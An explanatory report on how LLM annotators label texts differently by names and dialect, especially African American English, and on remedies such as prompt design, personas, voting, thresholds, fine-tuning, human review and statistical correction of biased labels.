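The other 2,848 results don't prove that names made no difference. The number of judgements implies about 750 pairs per test for most models. If one pair in ten received different answers, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, so a gap of that size in a single model would be indistinguishable from noise. Because the tests are this noisy, the gaps that reached significance probably overstate the effect. On the question about aggression, only one model had a significant gap for Black names, and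 it was 5.7 points, almost five times the average for all models.

For small gaps, the agreement among models is better evidence than the significance tests. Chance alone would seldom put 18 of 19 models on the same side. But the models were trained on overlapping text and tested on the same introductions with the same names, so their results aren't independent.

Names are imperfect cues. Törnberg picked names from American voter records that a language model associated most closely with phrases such as "African American person". The list of Arab names includes Rajesh and Arlene, and the list for Black women includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest an older person. Some of the measured gap could therefore reflect age or class as well as ethnicity.

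Stating the speaker's ethnicity outright also had little effect on the strongest model in another study. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) put phrases such as "The Indian person said" before 3,000 sentences. GPT-4 Turbo changed its hate speech label for 2.3% of sentences when the speaker was African American and 1.8% when the speaker was British. The British rate was nearly as high, so most of the changes probably came from turning a direct statement into a quotation. The much smaller Llama 3 8B changed 24.0% of its labels for an African American speaker and 12.7% for a British one, a difference that the quotation alone can't explain. These figures include changes in both directions, so they measure instability more than over-flagging.

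### Dialects

Törnberg found much larger effects from dialect. The experiment used 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each in both standard American English and African American English. The rewriting followed a list of nine documented features, including leaving out forms of "to be", using "ain't" and double negatives, and writing "-in'" for "-ing". The models answered 14 questions about the introductions and judged whether the messages were toxic and whether they were angry.

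The table gives average gaps across the 19 models, in percentage points. A positive number means the Black name or African American English received more "yes" answers.

| Question | Black name instead of White name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| **Professional tone** | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| **Educated speaker** | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| **Hireable** | +3.1 | −30.5 |
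| **Self-disciplined** | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| **Poor** | +0.5 | +7.8 |
| **Toxic** | not asked | +9.1 |

All 19 models rated African American English as less professional than standard English, and 18 rated it as more toxic. The models were also 15.3 points more likely to call a message angry when it was in African American English. For Llama 4 Maverick, the share of introductions with a professional tone fell from 94% in standard English to zero in African American English. The same model judged that the speaker had likely been in prison in 22% of the African American English cases and none of the standard English ones.

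The toxicity gap may be a more serious error than the larger gap in professionalism. African American English has its own consistent grammar, so Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for calling it less professional. But many people use "professional tone" to mean standard English, and the models may be reproducing that convention, however unfair it is. No similar convention can justify the toxicity gap, because leaving out "is" doesn't make a message ruder.

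However, the toxicity result rests on only 20 pairs of messages. A gap of 9.1 points across 20 messages is equivalent to fewer than two of them changing label completely. The messages expressed confrontation or frustration, so some may have deserved a toxic label in either dialect. The test shows that the models treated the dialects differently, but without human labels it can't show how often they flagged harmless messages.

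The models also received the texts in batches of ten that mixed standard English and African American English at random, which could lead a model to rate one dialect against the other. A pipeline that sends one post at a time might produce a smaller gap, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

Missing answers are another source of uncertainty. Törnberg excluded refusals and answers the software couldn't read. About 5% of answers were missing in the dialect experiment overall, but 20% to 25% were missing for the three Gemini models. If a fifth of the answers are missing for each dialect, the true gap could in principle differ from the measured one by around 20 points in either direction. An error that large is unlikely, since Törnberg found no sign that any model refused one dialect more often than the other. In the experiment on names, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned only 70% of its answers.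 Törnberg attributes this to safety filters in one place and to output format problems in another. A team can avoid this ambiguity by counting refusals separately for each version of a pair.

The models were current when Törnberg tested them between January and March 2026, but developers have since released newer ones. The agreement across models from nine developers makes it less likely that the bias was specific to one company's training, but a team can't infer from it how large the gap is in the model it uses now.

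### Constructed dialect and real posts

Rewriting a text in a dialect changes much more than swapping one word does, and it is easy to make mistakes. Malik and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to rewrite their 3,000 sentences in five dialects. One original was a threat to shoot children. In the British version, it became a complaint about "young whippersnappers" with a proposal for a "British bashing", and the model's label changed from hateful to not hateful. The new label may have been reasonable, because the threat had become milder. Another original was a harmless remark about putting something back after a procedure. The African American version added that the speaker had no time for mess, and the model labelled it hateful. In another 372 cases, Llama 3 8B returned a refusal instead of a rewritten sentence.

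The British dialect is a useful control. GPT-4 Turbo changed its label for 10.5% of sentences rewritten in British dialect and 8.5% of those rewritten in African American dialect. If prejudice against African American speakers caused most of the changes, the British figure should have been lower, so much of the instability probably came from the rewriting. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the later, published version, again found that dialect changed labels more often than a stated identity did, and that larger models were more stable.

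Törnberg's fixed list of grammatical features avoids changes of meaning like these, but it leaves out much of what makes real African American English distinctive. Vocabulary mattered more than grammar in Harris and colleagues' tests, so a test that changes only grammar could miss a large part of the bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that synthetic text underestimates the effects of real dialect. Grammar triggered the most bias in its own tests, but these measured whether six models preferred to continue a text in standard English, not how they labelled it.

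FuzzE tests classifiers for bias by converting a dataset from standard English into African American English. According to a summary in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, its estimates correlated only moderately with those from real African American English. Constructed pairs are therefore useful for finding out whether dialect affects the labels, but less reliable for estimating how many real posts are affected.

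Tests on real posts have the opposite weakness, because posts in African American English and standard American English also differ in content. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had LLMs such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets and trained classifiers on the labels. They then ran the classifiers on real tweets in both dialects. The classifiers put tweets in African American English into categories such as hate and abuse more often, and had a higher false positive rate on them. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the share of these tweets put into such categories.

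The higher false positive rate matters more than the higher flagging rate, because tweets in the two dialects might contain different amounts of abuse. However, the false positive rate still depends on correct reference labels. Törnberg's pairs avoid that problem because the content stays the same within each pair. Neither study alone would be convincing about toxicity in real posts, but they have different weaknesses and their results agree in direction.

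Both studies used American dialects. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) built a test of LLM toxicity ratings covering 60 varieties from 10 clusters of related languages, using automatic rewriting and human-assisted translation to create the texts. Teams working in other languages can't simply translate English pairs. In Spanish, changing "hombre" (man) to "mujer" (woman) also changes articles and adjectives, so the versions differ by several words. A name that suggests an ethnic group in the United States may suggest nothing elsewhere, or only the parents' social class.

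### When the two versions deserve different labels

The method assumes that swapping the group leaves the correct label unchanged. This is reasonable for "I have a Muslim neighbour", but it can fail when a sentence draws on a stereotype. One of the HateXplain posts in the test by Hartmann and colleagues claims that Jews run the government and want to control the masses, and its matching version makes the same claim about Christians. The original repeats a conspiracy theory that has long incited violence. The version about Christians is also hostile, but it could pass for a political complaint in a country where most politicians are Christian, so a labeller that treats the original as worse isn't necessarily biased.

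The researchers analysed hateful and harmless sentences separately because the assumption is safer for harmless ones. Some of their pairs of terms are doubtful even in harmless sentences. They paired "arabic" with "christian", although one usually describes a language and the other a religion. They also paired "trans" with "straight", which compares gender identity with sexual orientation. A gap for such a pair could come from the change of subject.

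The meaning of praise can also depend on the group being praised. Fasching and Lelkes included positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan. Mistral's moderation service gave these sentences scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03 or less. Many moderation policies prohibit praise for violent groups, so under those policies a sentence calling Klan members great people should get a different label from one calling nurses great people. The two sentences should get the same label if toxicity is defined only as rude language.

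Sentences that called a group "great people" but referred to it by a slur divided the systems similarly. For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, compared with 0.018 to 0.142 for OpenAI's moderation service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently gave more weight to the slur, and OpenAI's service to the praise. Swapping a slur for a neutral name changes the tone as well as the group, so a difference in scores is expected. A fairer test would compare slurs of similar severity for different groups, though people may disagree about how severe each slur is.

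Policies that protect only some groups raise the same difficulty. These are the average scores for identical hateful sentences about Christians and "woke people":

| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI moderation service** | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| **Perspective API** | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
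| **DeepSeek V3** | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| **Mistral moderation service** | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

OpenAI's moderation service has by far the largest difference. If the labels are for hate speech, and the policy protects religion but not political opinion, that difference could be correct and Mistral's nearly equal scores could be the mistake. If the labels are for toxicity, the same insult should count equally against both groups. Fasching and Lelkes gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech, to see which standard each model would apply, so their results show that the systems disagree but not which one is right.

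A team testing its own pipeline can avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding in advance which groups its policy treats alike and pairing only those. Almost any policy treats "Muslim" and "Christian" alike, but one that covers only protected characteristics does not treat "Muslim" and "socialist" alike. The annotators' check should then remove most pairs in which a stereotype or history changes the meaning.

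Removing those pairs also removes the cases in which stereotypes matter most. The team can instead keep them and compare the gap between groups in the model's labels with the gap in human labels. The excess gap is (L_A − L_B) − (H_A − H_B), where A and B are the two groups, L is the share of versions that the model flags, and H is the share that human annotators consider toxic.

Suppose annotators consider 70% of a set of statements toxic when they are about Jews and 30% when they are about Christians, a human gap of 40 points. A labeller that flags 75% and 30% has a raw gap of 45 points, so its excess gap is 5 points. A labeller that flags 50% of each has no raw gap and would pass an ordinary matched-pair test, but its excess gap is −40 points because it flags too few of the statements about Jews and too many of those about Christians. Unlike the ordinary test, this calculation requires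 reference labels.

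## Reducing bias in the labels

Once a team has found a gap between groups, it can change the prompt, the model or how it processes the labels afterwards. Rewriting the prompt takes the least work, so most teams will start there. The team should check every remedy against both the false positive and false negative rates, because the easiest way to flag fewer harmless mentions of a group is to flag less text about that group, including attacks on it.

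### Rewriting the prompt

If a prompt asks only whether a text is toxic, the model has to supply its own definition. The effect of including one in the prompt depends on the model. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke 20 existing definitions into 14 components, recombined most of them into new definitions and tried these on three small LLMs. Adding a definition made Llama 3 8B catch more hate speech but also flag more harmless text, while it made Mistral 7B flag less harmless text. On the HateCheck test, Llama 3 did best with no definition, possibly because its training data included the test.

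Listing exceptions in a definition can reduce over-flagging, but it can also lead a model to miss more hateful texts. Without a definition, Mistral flagged 34.8% of the harmless HateCheck texts that resemble hate. With a definition that excluded attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions, it flagged 23.3% but missed more hateful texts. A definition that instead warned about coded language and irony reduced false flags less, to 28.4%, but also slightly reduced misses.

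The exception for attacks on personality suits a hate speech prompt but would be a mistake in a toxicity prompt, because personal attacks are toxic. A toxicity prompt needs exceptions for neutral mentions, abuse quoted to oppose it, and reclaimed slurs used within the group they target.

Definitions do not easily correct errors that come from how the model interprets a sentence. To find out why two models missed hate about women, Wang and Song compared the models' explanations for identical statements about different groups. Hy4 Preview described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 statements about women that Hy4 Preview missed. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the pattern is consistent.

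Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The excess miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek Flash, but neither change was statistically significant. Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition covers national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's output cited this omission as the reason for passing 13 statements that the model had previously flagged. Anyone who lists protected groups in a prompt should therefore check that the list covers every group in the study.

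The prompt can also separate mentioning a group from attacking it. One possible wording comes from *ELPO* (2025), which describes an automated prompt search that began with "Is the following text hate speech?" and ended with a page of rules. The rules count hostility as hate speech only if it is connected to a group's identity, and criticism or frustration alone doesn't count. The search changed many things at once, so its results don't show whether this rule helps. Two other rules look risky. One tells the model to answer "no" when the evidence is ambiguous, which would probably let implicit hate through. The other counts an insult to an individual only if it targets the person's group identity, a judgement Hy4 got wrong about women.

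A toxicity pipeline can avoid this second problem by asking about the abuse first. "I really can't stand women like you" is rude whether or not it attacks women as a group. The prompt could ask:

- Does the text insult, demean or threaten anyone, and if so, whom?
- Does it mention a demographic group?
- If it does both, is the group the target?

Only the first answer should decide the toxicity label, while the other two help the team analyse errors. For the comment about being glad to be gay, the model would have to name a target, and the only candidate is the line about being straight. The definition can specify in advance whether such teasing counts. The order of the questions also needs testing. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compared 12 task designs on 3,000 tweets with seven LLMs, varying whether the model judged offensiveness or hate first, judged them separately, or saw tweets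 in batches of six. It found the labels reliable but sensitive to task design.

Teams also commonly add labelled examples to the prompt. In the tests by Majumdar and colleagues, ten examples lowered both of Qwen 2.5 72B's error rates but made Llama 3.1 8B flag more harmless text. Draetta, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Testing LLMs’ Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection*, gave five small models two offensive and two harmless examples, and all five still labelled too many texts offensive. Every annotator had agreed on the chosen examples, so they included no borderline cases. Harmless mentions that the pipeline has wrongly flagged, paired with real attacks that use the same words, would probably be more useful. The team would then need to leave those texts out of its tests.

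Asking for an explanation before the label can also shift the balance of errors. In the same study, this lowered Ministral 8B's error rate from 73% to 57% on texts that annotators considered harmless, and raised it from 1% to 4% on offensive texts. But Gemma 7B's error rate hardly improved on harmless texts and rose from 9% to 45% on offensive ones. These figures count unreadable answers as errors, so some of the change may come from badly formatted output. Because the effect differs between models, a team has to test each change on the model it uses.

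### Telling the annotator the dialect

People are less likely to call a tweet offensive when they know it is in African American English. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race directly.

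| Information given | African American English tweets rated offensive to anyone | Rated offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| **Dialect** | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| **Author's likely race** | 30.1% | 18.0% |

These are the shares who answered "yes" instead of "no" or "maybe". Only the race instruction significantly changed how offensive the workers themselves found the tweets. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have avoided calling tweets offensive for fear of seeming prejudiced. The experiment didn't establish which tweets were harmless, so some of the decrease could come from workers excusing abuse.

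Dialect information had the opposite effect on LLMs. When Okpala and Cheng added it to the prompts, the models were more likely to put African American English tweets in categories such as hate, abuse and racism. One possible reason is that the prompt adds an identity term, "African American", to a tweet that may not contain any, and the term raises the score. The information may also lead the model to treat race as the tweet's topic, making a racism label more likely. Crowdworkers, by contrast, could use the information to reinterpret a word they had misread.

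Törnberg proposes that developers have corrected the biases that auditors can easily see, such as lower hiring scores for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", but left bias against dialects largely untouched. If so, naming the dialect should reduce bias, because it makes a hidden cue visible. Okpala and Cheng's result suggests the opposite. Both could be right if developers have corrected bias in judgments about hiring but not in judgments about hostility. Consistent with this, Törnberg found that Black names slightly raised ratings of aggression.

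To help separate these explanations, the team could tell the model that some standard English posts are in African American English. If the model then flags more of them, the mention of the dialect is causing the extra flags. The team could also try explaining particular words without naming a race or dialect, for example by noting that "ass" is often a mild intensifier. Until such tests show that dialect information improves the model's labels, it belongs in the instructions for human reviewers, not in the LLM's prompt.

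### Giving the model a persona

A prompt can also describe the annotator, for example by telling the model to answer as a Black woman with liberal views. This is meant to make the model judge a text as members of that group would.

Sun and colleagues tried a related approach with nine models, asking how offensive a person of a given gender or ethnicity would find a comment. Naming the ethnicity improved GPT-3.5's predictions of Black and Asian people's ratings but made no difference to GPT-4's predictions for Black people. For politeness ratings, it made both models' predictions for Black people worse. Some models also refused to answer more often when the prompt named groups such as Black people, which could leave gaps in the data for those groups.

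In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) gave four models personas built from gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, and asked them to find sexism in 326 English and 366 Spanish tweets. In English, accuracy fell by one to three points for every model, a drop small enough to be chance with so few texts. In Spanish, GPT-4o gained two points, while Llama 3.3 70B's F1 dropped from 0.62 to 0.51. The personas may have helped so little partly because there was little demographic effect to reproduce. The annotators' demographics explained at most 8% of the variation in the human labels, and most of the rest came from the tweets.

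The same study put words associated with sexism in bold, which raised the smallest model's accuracy in English from 0.50 to 0.59 but didn't consistently help the larger models. In a toxicity pipeline, this method could increase bias, because a list of influential words taken from a biased classifier would include identity terms.

*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) found that models identified hate against a minority more accurately when playing a member of that minority than when playing an outsider. Making the personas more detailed narrowed the difference in error rates between insider and outsider personas, but this doesn't necessarily make the labels equally accurate for texts about different groups.

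In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2025) gave two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, 1,000 short personas, such as a retiree in Auckland who holds Sunday barbecues. The toxicity labels varied much more across personas than they did by chance, and each persona had a consistent effect when repeated. But Mistral 7B's labels generally agreed less with the human majority when it had a persona, and Qwen2 7B's agreed only slightly more. In the tests by Draetta and colleagues, simple personas combining race, gender and politics hardly changed the labels.

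Personas therefore seem more useful for finding contested texts than for labelling them. A team can run several detailed personas and send people the texts that get different labels. Using one persona's label as the final label is harder to defend, especially if the team tried many personas and kept the one that scored best on its test set.

### Letting several models vote

Majority voting works well when models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each flag 12% of harmless mentions and their errors are independent. At least two will flag the same harmless mention only about 4% of the time, so the vote cuts the false positive rate by about two thirds. If each model also misses 20% of toxic texts, again independently, the vote misses about 10%.

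Now suppose that all three models flag the same 8% of harmless mentions, perhaps because they contain reclaimed slurs, and only their remaining errors are independent. The vote still flags about 8.5%. Adding more models would hardly help, because the vote can't remove an error that every model makes.

Real models share many errors. The four models that Wang and Song tested were all wrong together on 26 cases, compared with about 2.7 expected if their mistakes had been independent within each type of test case. The problem is worse for dialect. In Törnberg's experiment, 18 of the 19 models rated African American English as more toxic, so almost any panel drawn from them would be biased in the same direction.

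Voting is more promising for biases that only some models have. In Wang and Song's tests, Hy4 missed about 30 hateful statements about women, while MiniMax missed two. A panel that includes MiniMax and GLM would probably catch many of the statements Hy4 missed, although MiniMax also raised the most false alarms on counter-speech. The team can flag a text when any model flags it, which reduces missed abuse but increases over-flagging, or require all models to agree, which does the reverse. Running one model several times removes only its random variation. A panel of three models costs roughly three times as much as a single model.

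### Setting a threshold for each group

If the pipeline produces scores, a team can require a higher score before flagging a text that mentions an over-flagged group. This works best when the model separates toxic from harmless texts within each group but scores one group's texts too high. In the earlier example, harmless texts that mentioned a group scored 0.6, while toxic texts that didn't mention it scored 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7 for texts that mention the group and 0.3 for the others, the pipeline labels every text in the example correctly.

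In practice, the scores of harmless and toxic texts overlap, so a higher threshold also lets more attacks through. Suppose a team raises the threshold for one group until the false positive rate falls from 12% to 2%. Among 450 harmless mentions of the group, that removes 45 wrong flags. If the share of toxic texts caught also falls from 80% to 60%, the pipeline misses 10 more attacks out of 50. The change helps people who write about the group but harms the targets of abuse, who may be the same people. Adjusting group thresholds reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, and only a better model or more information can reduce both.

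Group-specific thresholds are also hard to apply in practice. The pipeline must identify which group a text mentions, which requires a second labeller with its own errors. Coded references and dialect are hard to detect, and some texts mention two groups with different thresholds. People who learn the rule could add a group's name to an abusive post to get a more lenient threshold. Small groups also rarely have enough reference labels to set a threshold.

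Some people object on principle to judging identical insults by different standards. Supporters of group-specific thresholds can reply that a single threshold doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. The LLMs that Fasching and Lelkes tested already applied different implicit cut-offs to different groups, and explicit thresholds at least let others see and challenge the choice. But the team still has to decide what to equalise. For example, a pipeline might catch 80% of toxic texts and flag 2% of harmless ones for each of two groups. If 10% of the texts about the first group and 2% of those about the second are toxic, 18% of the flags will be wrong for the first group and 55% for the second. Equalising these percentages would mean accepting different error rates for the two groups.

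An LLM annotator that answers only "toxic" or "harmless" has no threshold to adjust, and its stated confidence is a poor substitute. Wang and Song found no systematic difference between groups in how confident the models were in their errors, so a confidence threshold wouldn't have closed the gap for women.

### Fine-tuning on balanced or counterfactual data

Fine-tuning means training a model further on labelled examples, so it is possible only if the model's developer allows it. Balanced data includes enough harmless mentions of each group that the group's name no longer predicts the label. Dixon and colleagues used Wikipedia passages for this. Counterfactual data goes further by pairing each text with a copy that names a different group but has the same label. If "I can't stand trans people like you" and "I can't stand women like you" are both labelled hateful, the group named doesn't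 help the model predict the label.

An LLM can write the copies. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compares letting the LLM choose a replacement group with giving it a fixed list. The list makes it easier to control which groups appear, but either way someone must remove copies that deserve a different label from the original, such as a conspiracy theory about Jews rewritten to be about Christians. The training set needs attacks on groups as well as harmless mentions of them. Otherwise the model may learn that a group's name makes a text safe, and fail to flag attacks on that group.

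Most evidence for the size of the benefit comes from older, smaller classifiers. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) trained a classifier to detect abuse while preventing a second model from predicting whether the text was in African American English. The false positive rate on the dialect fell by 2.2% to 3.2% with no loss in overall performance, a small improvement given that such rates can reach 46%.

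Balancing the data doesn't correct wrong labels. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, describes a correction method in which researchers used GPT-3 to convert tweets from African American English into White-aligned English, then used the results to relabel the originals. A classifier trained on the new labels had a lower false positive rate on tweets in African American English. However, any mistakes in the conversion can carry over into the new labels. Labels from fluent speakers avoid this problem but cost more.

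### Sending texts to human reviewers

Human review can correct individual labels without changing the model. In the worked example, the labeller flagged 12% of harmless mentions of a group and missed 20% of toxic ones. The table shows the results of review for the 500 comments about the group, assuming reviewers make no mistakes.

| What reviewers read | Comments read | Wrong flags left | Toxic comments still missed |
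|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0 | 54 | 10 |
| **All flagged comments** | 94 | 0 | 10 |
| **All flagged comments and 100 random unflagged ones** | 194 | 0 | 7 or 8 |
| **Everything** | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Checking the 94 flagged comments is worthwhile because it removes all 54 wrong flags and requires reviewing only 9% of the labeller's 1,025 flags. But it doesn't catch the 10 toxic comments among the 406 that the labeller passed. A platform that reviews only flagged posts can therefore eliminate over-flagging without reducing under-flagging.

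To find the misses at lower cost, the team needs to guess which unflagged texts are mislabeled. Wang and Song found that low stated confidence is a good clue for GLM but a poor one for MiniMax. Disagreement between models, slurs, quotations and dialect are other signals. Relying on these signals alone would miss errors that every model makes with confidence, so reviewers should spend some of their time on a random sample, which can also supply data for a statistical correction.

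On a large platform, staff time is the main limit. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, in every language studied, fully automated moderation would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate. In its simulations, platforms' reported numbers of reviewers were too small to catch most hate. A larger workforce reviewing content chosen by AI could prevent most engagement with hate, and would cost less than the maximum regulatory fines. The study measured engagement with hate overall, so a platform could prevent most of it and still neglect abuse that targets a small group and is seen by few users.

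### When reviewers defer to the model

The figures in the table are for reviewers who make no mistakes. If reviewers accept half of the wrong flags, 27 harmless comments stay flagged, a false positive rate of 6%. Several experiments suggest that people follow a label the model has already proposed.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to tag themes in transcripts of community conversations. In the main experiment, five people tagged each of 200 passages. Without seeing any suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had picked. When other people saw GPT-4's tags first, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this increase, and the suggestions didn't make people work faster.

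The suggestions also inflated the model's measured performance. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the independent human labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A team that builds reference labels by having people approve an LLM's output would therefore overrate that LLM.

People may have accepted reasonable suggestions that they wouldn't have thought of themselves, since several themes could plausibly fit one passage. But people also defer to AI when there is one right answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures if they had to enter the correct figure each time they rejected one. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent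 effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites this experiment among others, concludes that how strongly people defer depends on the task, the interface and how accountable they are.

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech, found that hints from a model had little effect on agreement between annotators. The annotators labeled posts with hints, then 500 new posts without them. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without. If everyone had copied the hints, agreement should have been much higher with them. But the study compared annotators with each other, not with the model, so hints could still have shifted their labels in one direction. The annotators had also already worked with hints before the comparison.

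The safest arrangement is to hide the model's label until the reviewer has made a judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this method for multilingual text, with an expert settling disagreements afterwards. The model's labels still helped, sometimes pointing to examples that people had overlooked. In toxicity review, hiding the label isn't enough if reviewers know that the queue contains only flagged texts. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged texts solves this and also finds a few that the model should have flagged. Keeping a flag should also take as much effort as removing it. If only removal requires a written reason, tired reviewers will probably leave wrong flags in place.

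Reviewers should be fluent in the dialect of the texts they check. For tweets rich in African American English, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) used reference labels only from African American annotators who spoke the dialect. Judged against those labels, a popular emotion classifier wrongly detected anger in 60% of such tweets, compared with 25% of tweets in general American English. Reviewers who misread the dialect in the same way as the classifier would have approved many of those mistakes.

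## Correcting conclusions drawn from biased labels

Better prompts, group thresholds and human review all leave some errors. A platform has to accept the effects of these errors, because each wrong label affects a particular post. Researchers often need only accurate percentages, for example to find out whether comments about one group are more toxic than other comments. They can correct the model's percentages with a modest sample of human labels.

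### How an accurate labeller creates a false gap

The labeller in the earlier worked example had an overall accuracy of 95.75%. It caught 80% of toxic comments, but it also flagged 12% of the harmless comments that mentioned a group and 2% of the other harmless comments. Toxic comments made up 10% of both the comments that mentioned the group and those that didn't, so a study should find no difference. But the labeller flagged 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 12% = 18.8% of the comments that mentioned the group, and 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 2% = 9.8% of the others. A researcher who counted the flags would report that comments about the group are nearly twice as likely to be toxic. Collecting more comments would only make this false finding more statistically significant.

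The gap of 9 percentage points comes entirely from differential error, labelling error whose rate depends on the variable under study. Errors at the same rate in both sets can't create a gap, but they multiply the true gap by the true positive rate (the share of toxic texts caught) minus the false positive rate. If the labeller caught 80% of toxic comments and flagged 2% of harmless ones in both sets, true toxicity rates of 15% and 10% would produce a measured gap of 3.9 points instead of 5.

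Differential error can also hide a real gap. Suppose a labeller catches 50% of toxic comments about disabled people and 80% of other toxic comments, and flags 2% of harmless comments in each set. If 16% of the comments about disabled people are toxic and 10% of the others are, the labeller flags 9.7% of the first set and 9.8% of the second. Models differ in which errors they make, so, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out, a researcher's finding may depend on which model they choose.

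Current models make differential errors with no obvious link to demographics. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared LLM labels with crowdworkers' labels on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the harmless comments with no "you" or related word, and 51% of those with four or more. Comments deeper in a reply thread address someone more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while the crowdworkers' labels show it falling by 0.12. When the researchers rewrote "you" in the third person in a 5% sample, two thirds of the false rise disappeared. If comments about a group mostly appear in arguments between users, this error could produce a false gap in toxicity for that group even if the model ignored the group's name.

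High agreement with human labels doesn't rule out this problem. Yue and Vance proved that a labeller could flag the right number of these comments and agree with the crowd at a kappa of 0.9, yet its labels could still show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

### Correcting a percentage with error rates

If a share p of the texts is toxic, the share that the labeller flags is p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate. Solving for p gives the usual correction:

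p = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For comments that mention the group, this is (18.8 − 12) ÷ (80 − 12) = 10%. For the others, it is (9.8 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) = 10%. The false gap disappears, but only because each calculation uses the error rates for its own set of comments. A researcher who had measured only the overall false positive rate of 2.5% would get a worse answer than one who made no correction:

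| | Mentions the group | Other comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True share of toxic comments** | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 points |
| **Share the labeller flags** | 18.8% | 9.8% | 9.0 points |
| **Corrected with separate error rates** | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 points |
| **Corrected with the pooled false positive rate** | 21.0% | 9.4% | 11.6 points |

Subtracting 2.5% from both figures doesn't change the gap, but dividing by 0.775 enlarges it. The pooled correction assumes that errors have shrunk a real difference, so it enlarges a false one. Haiku flagged about 65% of toxic comments and 19% of harmless ones, so the pooled correction also divides the false rise in its labels by about 0.46. Yue and Vance report that this increased the rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

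Even with separate rates, the accuracy of the corrected percentage depends on the accuracy of the error rates. The 12% false positive rate was estimated from 450 harmless comments, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the true rate were 9%, the corrected share of toxic comments would be 13.8%, and if it were 15%, the share would be 5.8%. A researcher who reports "10%" without this uncertainty overstates how precisely the share is known. The error rates must also come from texts with a share of counter-speech and other difficult cases similar to that in the texts being corrected.

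### How errors spread through a regression

Most studies use regression to relate toxicity to several other variables, and a labelling error linked to one variable can distort the result for another. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) demonstrated this with Perspective API and 448,000 news comments that people had also labelled. Perspective had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79. Its errors were weakly correlated (0.121) with whether a comment disclosed race or ethnicity, and it was more likely to wrongly label such comments toxic. The dataset seems to be the one in which Jigsaw's crowdworkers marked every group a comment referred to, so "disclosure" probably includes remarks about other people's race.

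The researchers then used a regression to predict toxicity from the number of likes a comment received, whether it disclosed race or ethnicity, and the interaction between the two. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when the regression used Perspective's labels, but there was no detectable relationship when it used the human labels. Perspective's errors were almost uncorrelated with likes (0.007), so a researcher who checked only whether the errors depended on likes would have had little warning. The false effect was small, but in a sample this large a small effect can easily be statistically significant.

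When the researchers reversed the question and predicted disclosure from likes and toxicity, Perspective's labels produced the opposite mistake, obscuring a direct relationship between likes and disclosure. In a linear regression with one explanatory variable, labelling errors that are unrelated to anything else only weaken real effects, which makes a study cautious. Many researchers assume this is always true, but it needn't be with several variables or in a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome.

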